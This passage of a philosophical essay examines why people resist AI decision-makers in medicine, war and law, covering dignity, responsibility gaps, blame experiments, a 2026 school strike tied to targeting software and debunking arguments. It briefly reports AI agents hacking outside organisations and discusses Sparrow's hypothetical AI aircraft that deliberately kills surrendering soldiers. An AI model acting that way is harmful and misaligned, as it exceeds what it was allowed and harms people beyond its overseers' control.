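If care from a machine were disrespectful in itself, we would expect people to object to it for strangers too. The result about other patients suggests that they mainly worried that they themselves might be exceptions.

Critics pointed out that in three of the studies, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, people on average preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and weigh that reluctance against other considerations. People will apparently give up some individual attention for better results, as most did when HealthComp had the higher success rate.

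Later tests give the explanation mixed support. Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, asked more than 1,000 people in Denmark and France whether they would want a doctor or an AI to diagnose them for Covid-19. About one in ten chose the AI. Fear that an AI would overlook what was unusual about them did not reliably predict their choice, but people who feared that a doctor would do so were more likely to choose the AI. Respondents in France were about equally worried about neglect by a doctor and by an AI (0.69 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). The analysis may understate the effect of fearing neglect by an AI, because it held trust in the AI constant, and people may distrust an AI because they expect it to overlook them.

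In a US survey experiment, *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 53% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic rose by 48% when respondents read that its system was more accurate than specialists, and by 27% when they read that its staff would listen carefully to their values and goals. The staff would do the listening, so people may have wanted a human listener more than a program that could use what they said.

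But a doctor's involvement does not always help. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* describes research by Reis and colleagues in which people trusted identical medical advice less, and found it less empathetic, when they believed an AI had produced it, whether alone or with a doctor.

Some of the fear probably comes from people mistakenly thinking their morals are more unusual than they are. Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, sorted people into 16 moral profiles according to how much they cared about harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants then saw an unlabelled bar chart of how common each profile was and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first of two studies, 88% picked a bar that was too short, and paying for correct guesses in the second made little difference. The 88% figure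 exaggerates the bias, because more people have common profiles than rare ones, so even random guesses would tend to be too short. But people also expected AI to be worse at scoring unusual profiles, and those who expected this most strongly thought it would do worse at scoring their own.

A program that uses only a patient's age and blood pressure will miss a rare allergy, but one that uses the whole medical record may catch something a doctor would miss in a ten-minute appointment. The fear of being treated as a standard case therefore tracks a real problem with some programs, and should fade when a program takes more of the patient's circumstances into account.

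### The dignity of soldiers

The most developed version of the complaint that no person makes the decision comes from philosophers debating autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. On this view, a soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant before firing acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that this relation between killer and killed is missing when an autonomous weapon selects a target, because nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

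Sparrow also raises a serious objection to this argument. Unless the weapon is a moral agent, we can think of it as a tool that an officer uses to kill, so the relation holds between the officer and the target. The officer doesn't know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who lays a landmine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow replies that many people are uneasy about those weapons too, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the harder it is to see the officer as the killer. But he accepts that at least some planned autonomous weapons are probably just tools.

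Sparrow therefore also argues that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because of the contempt it expresses. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and thinks the best explanation is that people see such killing as treating the enemy like vermin. If he is right, killing with robots is disrespectful for now, but would stop being so if the convention changed. The survey is weak evidence for such a convention, though, because respondents may just have feared that robots would kill the wrong people.

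Skerker and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on public opinion. They compare soldiers with police officers. An arrest would normally violate a person's rights, but in a just state people give up some of their protection so that the police can protect everyone. Similarly, someone who volunteers as a soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the laws of war, and in return gains permission to attack them.

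On this account, soldiers give up that right only to beings that can bear moral duties, which in practice means other people. An enemy that sent trained dogs or children to kill them would wrong them too. An officer also cannot pass the permission on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her financial records cannot assume he may send them to another firm. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the agreement between soldiers, even if the weapon hits only legitimate targets. A cruise missile is different because a person who can bear duties has chosen its target.

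A critic can object to Skerker and colleagues that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is a tool, so the officer does the killing, while a weapon that can follow them is perhaps the kind of agent to which soldiers could give up their right. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. But they argue that a sophisticated weapon could follow the rules better than soldiers do, because it can take in more information and act on it faster, and still not understand why killing matters.

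That reply shows why soldiers might be unable to give permission to the weapon itself, but not why they couldn't give an enemy officer permission to use it. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers accept the rules of war partly because the rules spare them needless suffering. Since no soldier negotiates these rules, their acceptance has to mean what they would have reason to accept. They would have good reason to accept the use of an autonomous weapon if it were less likely to kill them after they had surrendered.

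### Whether a human killer shows more respect

Being killed by a machine violates a soldier's dignity only if human killers usually show more respect. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, considers the proposal that machines fall short because they lack emotion, since only someone who can feel loss understands what it means to take a life. But soldiers in battle rarely have time for such feelings. A frightened soldier may see the person in front of him as little more than an obstacle to his own survival, and strong emotion can also distort what people see. Lim cites a 2007 case in Iraq in which an American helicopter gunner mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people.

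Skerker and colleagues could answer that respect requires only the capacity to appreciate the value of life, which the frightened soldier still has. But the person he shoots gains nothing from a capacity that the soldier doesn't use. The capacity might matter if the victim has time to surrender or beg for mercy, because a person might be moved to spare them. Yet victims have no more chance of moving a bomber crew above the clouds than of moving a machine.

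Comparisons with other weapons raise the same doubt. Lim quotes Michael Horowitz, who asks why a quick death from a machine's bullet is worse than being set on fire or hit by a cruise missile. Lim also discusses Dieter Birnbacher's claim that victims don't care whether the weapon that threatens them has a crew. Lim doesn't think this settles the matter, because people can suffer an indignity without knowing it. In the film *The Truman Show*, the producers humiliate a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. So a machine could in principle wrong a victim who can't tell it from a crewed weapon, but critics of autonomous weapons still have to explain what the wrong is.

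The word "dignity" does not supply that explanation. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, found that writers use it for several different things:

| Meaning of dignity | How an autonomous weapon might affect it |
|---|---|
| The equal worth of every person, which nobody can lose | Its use might fail to acknowledge that worth, but could not remove it |
| High rank, which modern societies extend to everyone | Death at the hands of a lesser thing might be an insult |
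| A set of basic rights, including relief from suffering | Constant fear of attack could violate them |
| A life with certain basic abilities, such as moving about freely | Death, injury and fear would all take these away |

The objections about fear, injury and loss of freedom apply equally to remotely controlled drones. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend human dignity, but that other weapons do too, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone. She is more convinced by the objection that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. That objection is about performance, so it would lose its force if machines became better than soldiers at making this distinction.

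### What judges, doctors and citizens owe people

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) makes a stronger case by turning from war to relationships in which one person already has duties to another, such as judge and defendant or doctor and patient. Susienka argues that judges and doctors owe defendants and patients a human decision when the stakes are high, even if an AI would reach the same decision.

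Susienka's argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that everyone is owed simply as a moral agent. She thinks that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, this respect requires a person to take responsibility for the decision while appreciating what it will do to that individual's life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that a judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by a program has not done it.

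She thinks decision-makers also lose something when machines replace them. Applying a law to a particular defendant forces a judge to ask whether the law is just. Citizens who leave such decisions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society and lose the habits of judgment that democracy needs.

Having a person approve the program's decisions may not be enough, because people who supervise such systems are under pressure to accept the output. This fits the slider experiment, in which most workers saw no value in a human who would almost certainly follow the rule.

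Susienka's argument is less convincing when she says that people deserve a judgment about their own case rather than a report about people who resemble them statistically. When a doctor says that Jason's operation has a 5% chance of killing him, that figure also comes from what happened to other patients. Good judgment about an individual nearly always draws on experience with similar people, and a program may be able to account for more of the differences between them than a person can.

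Having a human decide also does little to guarantee respect. A judge who spends three minutes on a file does not bear much moral weight, and one who refuses parole because of a prisoner's race insults him more seriously than an accurate program would. Susienka could say that these judges fail in the same duty and that the remedy is better judges, which is right where better judges are available. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone with experience of biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge. Similarly, in Frank and colleagues' survey, people who feared that doctors would overlook them were more likely than others to choose the AI, though few people chose it overall.

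### A parole hearing, a triage queue and a missile strike

Suppose a parole board and a program would both refuse to release a prisoner, for the same reasons. The prisoner still loses something if only the program decides. The decision depends partly on whether he has changed, and he cannot explain himself to a person who has the authority to release him if persuaded. The state is also keeping him locked up, so it seems fair that someone acting for it should listen to him and answer his objections, and there is usually time to do so. Respect plausibly requires a human decision-maker in this case, who is free to reject the program's recommendation.

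That requirement applies mainly to refusals. A prisoner the program would release has little reason to insist on a hearing first, although his victims might. And if the board wrongly detained many more people than the program would, prisoners could reasonably choose the program. Researchers could test whether people care about the hearing itself by comparing reactions to two boards that reach the same decision, one with the power to overrule the program and one without. If people objected as much to the board with that power as to the program alone, a chance to be heard would not explain their aversion.

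In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides which patients a doctor should see first. The nurse relies mainly on signs such as breathing and pulse, and doesn't judge anyone's character or past. Treating everyone by the same standard is a form of respect, since nobody should wait longer because of their manners or accent. If a program is better at spotting the patient with a heart attack, respect for the patients is a reason to use it. Someone should still be available to listen when a patient says the pain has got worse, but that person doesn't need to set the order.

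Most people would probably dislike the program anyway, since nine in ten of Frank and colleagues' respondents preferred a doctor during the pandemic. Trust in the AI best predicted their choice, which suggests they worried more about mistakes than disrespect. The case for a person is stronger when the hospital has one ventilator left and must refuse it to somebody. The patient who goes without, or the family, should at least hear the reasons from someone who can reconsider the decision.

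In the missile strike case, an officer orders an attack on an enemy fleet. The officer can choose a ship and fire a cruise missile at it, or send an autonomous weapon that will choose a ship when it arrives. Either way, the officer attacks a sailor below deck as a member of an enemy crew, and the sailor gets no individual consideration and no chance to speak. Respect may require that a person decide to attack the fleet, but it is hard to see why it would require a person to choose the ship.

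A weapon that searches a city for fighters is more troubling, because it has to classify individuals and may kill a man for carrying something that looked like a rifle. The man has a strong claim to careful identification and a chance to surrender. If a soldier could hear him shout that he is unarmed and hold fire, sending the soldier is more respectful. But if the alternative to the weapon is a pilot who has four seconds to decide from a blurred image, the man has a claim to whichever is less likely to kill him by mistake.

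## The objection that no one can be held to account

If a pilot mistakes an unarmed man for a fighter and kills him, the man's family can demand an explanation from the pilot, and a military court can try the pilot. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, the family may not know whom to ask. Someone who objects to machines for this reason wants somebody to answer for the harm, and needn't care whether the machine has a mind or shows respect.

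### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person or organisation can fairly be held responsible, because none of them controlled or foresaw what it did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, illustrate the underlying principle with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is not to blame for the damage. Matthias thought that the designers, owners and users of a learning machine could be blameless in the same way.

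Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. It knows that they are surrendering and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

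1. The aircraft cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
2. The programmer and the commanding officer are not responsible either, because they did not control the decision. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow also thinks that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

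In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher added the psychological claim that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no fitting target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He feared that people would punish the wrong person, that companies would shift blame onto their robots, and that trust in the law would erode if harms kept going unpunished. Kneer and Christen caution that the evidence on whether people are natural retributivists is mixed.

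The main reply to Sparrow is an objection to his second step. The officer chose to send an aircraft whose decisions nobody could fully predict, though not to bomb the prisoners. The comparison with parents is weak, because children grow up whatever their parents want, whereas an officer can leave the aircraft in its hangar. The officer can also be responsible without having foreseen this particular attack. Someone who lets a half-trained guard dog loose beside a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they couldn't have predicted which one. Similar reasoning applies to the company that sold the aircraft and the government that bought it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

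This reply doesn't cover every harm. Suppose a hospital tests HealthComp on thousands of past cases and monitors its results, and Jason still dies because of a fault in the program that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody is to blame, just as nobody would be to blame if he died of a reaction to the anaesthetic that no doctor could have predicted. We don't conclude from such deaths that hospitals should stop performing surgery.

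Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case, because what it did looks like a crime. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much robust intuitions call for. An officer who deployed the aircraft carelessly is guilty of recklessness, which seems too little for the deliberate killing of prisoners. Whether there is really a gap depends on whether the aircraft understood what it was doing. If it didn't, nobody murdered the prisoners, and recklessness is the worst thing anyone did. If it did, perhaps the aircraft itself deserves blame.

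Sparrow has in mind a machine that can choose but cannot suffer. Such a machine would leave a real gap in accountability, at least for people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The prisoners' families could still get an explanation, compensation and a change of policy from the army that sent the machine.

### Where people put the blame

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI in the other. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, although many philosophers expect people to find it strange to blame a machine. They also partly excused the human who worked with it. If commanders are responsible for what they deploy,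 this gives them a way to escape blame they deserve.

Blaming a machine doesn't always reduce the blame people receive, however. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, had 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as one in which equipment on a production line impales a worker's shoulder with a metal rod. Participants rated the equipment as more able to think when it was called an "autonomous fabrication robot" instead of a "fabrication machine". Across the stories, they also blamed equipment labeled as a robot more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but their blame for the manager in charge of safety did not change. In another experiment, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when it was more sophisticated, but did not blame the humans responsible for it any less.

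People also blame manufacturers and executives. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared identical harms caused by human drivers and autonomous cars, and by human soldiers and robot soldiers. People blamed a driver or soldier more than someone who used an autonomous car or sent a robot. As the human became less involved in the harm, or was unaware of the programming that led to it, people shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. This shift is roughly what the reply to Sparrow recommends, since it puts the blame on those who had control.

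Acting on an AI's advice also seems to offer no more protection from punishment than acting on a human's. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people spend their own money to punish real participants who had behaved selfishly. The punishers were more lenient when an adviser had encouraged the selfishness, and equally lenient whether the adviser was a human or an AI. However, they considered the selfish person more responsible after AI advice than after human advice.

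### What happens when the AI cannot pay

In most of these experiments, people could blame a machine as much as they liked without anyone losing money. In a lawsuit, someone has to bear the cost, but an AI is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the AI's share of the blame.

In one study, 199 people in the United States served as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided all the fault again among the other three.

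About 36% of the jurors assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one story, giving 97 verdicts that blamed it. In 71 of these, the company did not take on all of the AI's share once jurors could no longer blame the AI. The victim's share rose in 40 of the 71, and in 17 of those the user's share rose too. In the other 31, only the user's share rose.

Three jurors who began with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript ended up in different places:

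| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Suppose the victim lost $100,000 when the manuscript leaked, and the law reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault. Juror A's verdict would award up to $90,000 and Juror C's up to $75,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars the claim, so the victim would get nothing under any of the three verdicts.

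Juror B scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is how American law usually handles the share of a defendant who can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made a separate count of shifts that went beyond rescaling. By that measure, blame moved from the AI to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts, and to the victim specifically in 13.

The victims in these stories played some part in what happened to them. The one who lost his data had ignored two emails recommending backups, so a juror could reasonably reconsider and assign him more of the fault. Also, no group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts. Still, it is worrying that the person harmed could end up paying for a machine's mistake, because no legal principle transfers an AI's share of the fault to the victim. Employers, by contrast, are generally liable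 for their employees' negligence at work, and a court could treat a company's AI the same way.

### The moral crumple zone

The user of a machine may also take blame that belongs elsewhere. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

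Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room gave no direct reading of the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. The operators did make a mistake, but other people had made it easy to make.

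Elish's account may seem to conflict with the finding that people shift blame to manufacturers when a human is less involved. The difference is probably due to the information people have. McManus and colleagues varied the human's involvement in the story itself, whereas early news reports tend to describe the person at the controls and leave out the design of the control room. The crumple-zone effect may also be strongest where a person is nominally in charge, as in the shared-control cars and the bank-loan teams, where people tended to put more responsibility on the human. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver at the wheel was the one facing possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

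This complicates the popular remedy of keeping a human in the loop. If a doctor has ten seconds to approve each of HealthComp's decisions, the hospital has somebody to blame, but the decisions are hardly more accountable.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

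US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls had separated the school from the base since about 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

The dispute is over the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir that worked with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the school strike and that human error was a likely cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported much the same from former military officials and others, and added that AI might have caught the error by comparing satellite images. He thought critics had rushed to blame the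 machine.

In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied on Maven too much. The staff expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Instead, Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

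According to Stan (2026), *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Reports differ even on what Claude's job was. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. Bloomberg's sources described staff who wrongly expected Maven to warn them, whereas CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

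Human error and over-reliance on software are compatible explanations, since relying on software for a check it was not built to do is a human error. None of these accounts describes a responsibility gap of Sparrow's kind, because nobody suggests that Maven did something its makers could not have foreseen. If the officials are right, Maven processed an outdated record and returned an outdated target.

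Many people might answer for that. Someone left the database uncorrected, and commanders wanted a pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time for checks. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90%, and no one on them reviewed the site. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that its failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, and by September the US government still had not publicly accepted responsibility. Nor had the Pentagon released its review, which had been almost complete for months.

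Amodei is right that a human decides in many systems, but that leaves open which human decides and whether that person has the time and information to decide well. Palantir's statement may also be accurate. The families in Minab could accept both claims and still have no one to hold accountable for the strike.

### Machines or institutions

Armies have avoided accountability even when AI played little part. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. The assessments describe flawed intelligence and rushed targeting, and in one case the "object" that a strike hit was a child. None of the deadly failures the newspaper singled out led to a finding of wrongdoing.

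So the aversion seems to track a real defect, but one that lies mostly in institutions. Machines can make it worse by letting an organisation make decisions faster than anyone can check them, by spreading the work over more companies, and by giving each participant something else to blame. People who have watched this happen have good reason to distrust the next system, even if its error rate is low.

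Institutions can change, though. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to newly released AI products, so victims won't have to prove negligence. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to recover the full award from either. That would protect victims when the user has no money. It would not help in the 23 verdicts where only the victim's share rose. A rule giving the AI's share to the company would work better in those cases. Armies could name the officer who must verify each target and give that officer enough time to refuse.

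Agents that choose more of their own steps will test these arrangements, because they will probably do more things that nobody specifically predicted. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. But each published incident makes it harder for a developer to say that it could not have expected trouble.

If the objection is about accountability, it should depend on who has agreed to answer for the machine. Imagine two hospitals that use HealthComp with the same results. One has accepted liability for HealthComp's decisions and named a doctor who can overrule it and must explain any death to the family. At the other, the hospital and the software company each disclaim responsibility in their contract. Jason's mother has a good reason to refuse the second hospital that doesn't apply to the first. An experiment could describe both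 hospitals to people and test whether they object much less to the first. If they object equally to both, a lack of accountability is not what bothers them.

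## When explaining an intuition discredits it

If people objected equally to HealthComp at both hospitals, a critic might attribute the objection to something morally irrelevant, such as having watched films about murderous robots as a child, and conclude that nobody needs to take it seriously. This would be a debunking argument, an argument that a belief lacks support because its cause does not depend on whether the belief is true.

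The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated such arguments with a pill that produces a belief. Dale and Saad (2024) give a version about trees in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a paper on what these arguments mean for AI. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The pill would have given you this belief wherever baobabs grew, so you no longer have a good reason for it. But you haven't learned that it is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

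Applied to a moral intuition, the argument runs as follows:

1. A certain cause produces the intuition.
2. That cause would have produced it whether or not the intuition was correct.
3. So the intuition does not support the moral claim.

Philosophers call the news about the pill an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for the belief without giving a reason to believe the opposite. A survey that found no native baobabs in Australia would be a rebutting defeater because it would show that the belief was false. Learning that people object to HealthComp because of films would only undercut their objection. It would not show that HealthComp should decide about Jason, and it would not weaken other arguments against the program.

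The dispute is usually about the second premise, because every belief has a cause. Your eyes and brain cause your belief that it is raining, but they would have produced a different belief on a dry day. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) finds the same step from explanation to doubt in disputes about colour, religion, free will and mathematics.

### Evolution, framing and unfamiliarity

Evolution gives people some responses that no longer serve them well. A sweet tooth helped our ancestors when food was scarce, and now it contributes to obesity. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer suspect that some intuitions about killing are similar. Most people would turn a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five, but most would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one to save five.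 Greene and Singer suggest that pushing someone triggers a strong emotional response that turning the trolley does not, because our ancestors knew only violence at close quarters.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that five lives matter more than one, as well as our abilities in mathematics and science, so an evolutionary origin alone can't discredit a belief. Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street argue more carefully that moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors reproduce without being true. But that argument applies to moral beliefs in general, so it would undercut both the belief that HealthComp should decide because it saves more children and the belief that it shouldn't. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, concludes that nobody can consistently combine this general argument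 with evolutionary arguments against only some moral views.

Kahane also notes that evolutionary debunking presupposes objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks. Dale and Saad give the example of etiquette, where the argument has no force because people's attitudes determine what is polite. Sparrow claims that killing with robots is disrespectful partly by convention. If he is right, showing that the aversion comes from custom doesn't discredit it, because custom is part of what makes the killing disrespectful.

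Arguments from framing don't depend on evolution. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. When the researchers said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble that would save the same number on average. When the researchers said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The wording influenced people's choices, but the experiment doesn't show which wording led to the better choice.

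Greene's argument from unfamiliarity is the most relevant to machines. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he argues that quick intuitions are unreliable about problems with which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. It would take a "cognitive miracle", he writes, for them to be reliably right. He compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary photographs, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, which he recommends for unfamiliar problems.

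But it is hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar. A program that decides on spinal surgery is new, but people have long dealt with strangers who make decisions about their children and officials who apply a rule without listening. Greene treats persistent moral disagreement as a practical sign of unfamiliarity. If two people agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of them has a mistaken intuition. Both then have a reason to doubt their own intuitions, though they can't tell from the disagreement alone who is mistaken.

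Greene also thinks the argument favours judging acts by their consequences, because he attributes such judgments to reasoning and the opposing ones to emotion. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, report that many cognitive scientists reject this theory on empirical grounds. The warning about unfamiliar problems could still be right even if the theory is wrong.

### Why the aversion might be unreliable

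A critic of the aversion to machines can combine several of these arguments. People formed their moral intuitions by dealing with other people, and most have never met a program like HealthComp. Their idea of an intelligent machine may come largely from films, and their judgments change with a label or a drawing. If the aversion also fades as machines become familiar, even when people learn nothing new about them, then it looks like a reaction to strangeness.

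The evidence about wording and appearance supports part of this case. Participants blamed factory equipment slightly more when its name included the word "robot", but that name also included "autonomous", from which they may have inferred something about what the equipment could do. In one experiment, participants blamed a humanoid robot more than a mechanical-looking one for the same choice. But most of the aversion to CompNet's drone strike remained when the story no longer called the machine totally lacking in compassion.

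Films are a plausible cause of the aversion, but they are an unreliable guide to real machines. A friendly machine that works properly makes a dull plot, so screenwriters would show dangerous machines even if real ones were perfectly safe. A correlation between watching such films and disliking HealthComp would be weak evidence that the films cause the dislike, because people who already fear machines may enjoy films about them. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to watch different films and measure their reactions to HealthComp a few weeks later. Even a clear effect would not show how much of the original aversion came from films, since screenwriters may be exploiting a fear that audiences already have.

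The effects of exposure are also hard to interpret. Acceptance of AI has risen slowly in the published studies, but this may be because people learned that the systems work, rather than because they became familiar with them. In the admissions experiments, seeing a model's forecasts made people less willing to use it, because they saw its mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers could mention a program to people every day for a month without telling them anything about its results. If their objection faded, familiarity alone would be reducing it. That still wouldn't prove the objection mistaken, because people can get used to real wrongs.

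Another possibility is that people judge machines by a rule that works for friends. An essay from the Oxford Martin School describes nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, who saw people as less trustworthy if they would sacrifice one person to save several, and entrusted less money to them in a game. But participants trusted people who found the sacrifice difficult as much as people who refused to make it. The essay suggests that people distrust machines because machines decide by calculating and show no such conflict.

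A friend's readiness to calculate may be a bad sign, since he might one day decide that betraying you was worth it. But HealthComp is not a friend, and we can't judge its loyalty from the fact that it calculates the risk of an operation. Distrusting it for calculating might then be misplaced, like disgust at the harmlessly coloured meat. If the hospital has told the program to save as many patients as possible with the available beds, though, HealthComp might refuse Jason an operation because his bed could save two other children. His mother would then be right to suspect that it was not acting for him alone.

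### Why the explanation may not discredit it

Berker's main objection concerns the claim that an intuition responds to something morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer argue that people object to pushing the man because the harm is up close and personal, and that closeness makes no moral difference. Greene and Singer accept that brain scans and surveys cannot establish that closeness makes no difference, because that is a moral judgment. Berker replies that their argument then depends entirely on this judgment, because if the factor is irrelevant, we should ignore it whether the intuition comes from emotion or from reasoning.

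The same problem arises if someone says that people reject HealthComp merely because it is a machine, and that being a machine is irrelevant. Susienka thinks a person must take responsibility for a life sentence, so it matters a great deal to her whether a machine decides, and calling that difference irrelevant assumes she is wrong.

A debunker also has to correctly identify the factor behind an intuition. Greene and his colleagues first proposed that people object to a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. In Berker's counterexample, five people on a wheeled platform are in the path of a trolley. You can push the platform clear, but it will roll down a hill and kill a bystander. Your push creates a new threat and kills a particular person, yet the usual reaction is that you may do it. Greene has conceded that the proposal was wrong. The claim that people object to machines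 also has a counterexample, since participants preferred an AI to a human for checking suppliers against a company's rules.

Berker's objection leaves a useful role for experiments, which can identify what people are responding to even if they can't establish whether it matters morally. Suppose someone discovers that she blamed a robot only because the artist gave it a face. She will probably agree that the face was irrelevant, even if she still thinks robots should never make such choices. Debunking works best in cases like this, where both sides accept the moral premise.

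Explaining an intuition can also work against people who favour machines. Most participants chose HealthComp when they saw its higher success rate next to the doctor's. They may have been right, but percentages are easier to compare than respect or accountability, so the format may have led them to neglect considerations without numbers. Berker makes a parallel point about the footbridge case, where opponents of pushing can say that an intuition based only on the number of lives saved leaves out something morally important.

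In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) challenges the idea that intuitions are crude reflexes, drawing on research that treats the brain's emotional system as a flexible way of learning from experience. One of his examples is a defence lawyer in a murder trial who has strong evidence but senses, though she can't fully say why, that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from conviction and wins. Her feeling was a good guide because it came from years of courtroom experience.

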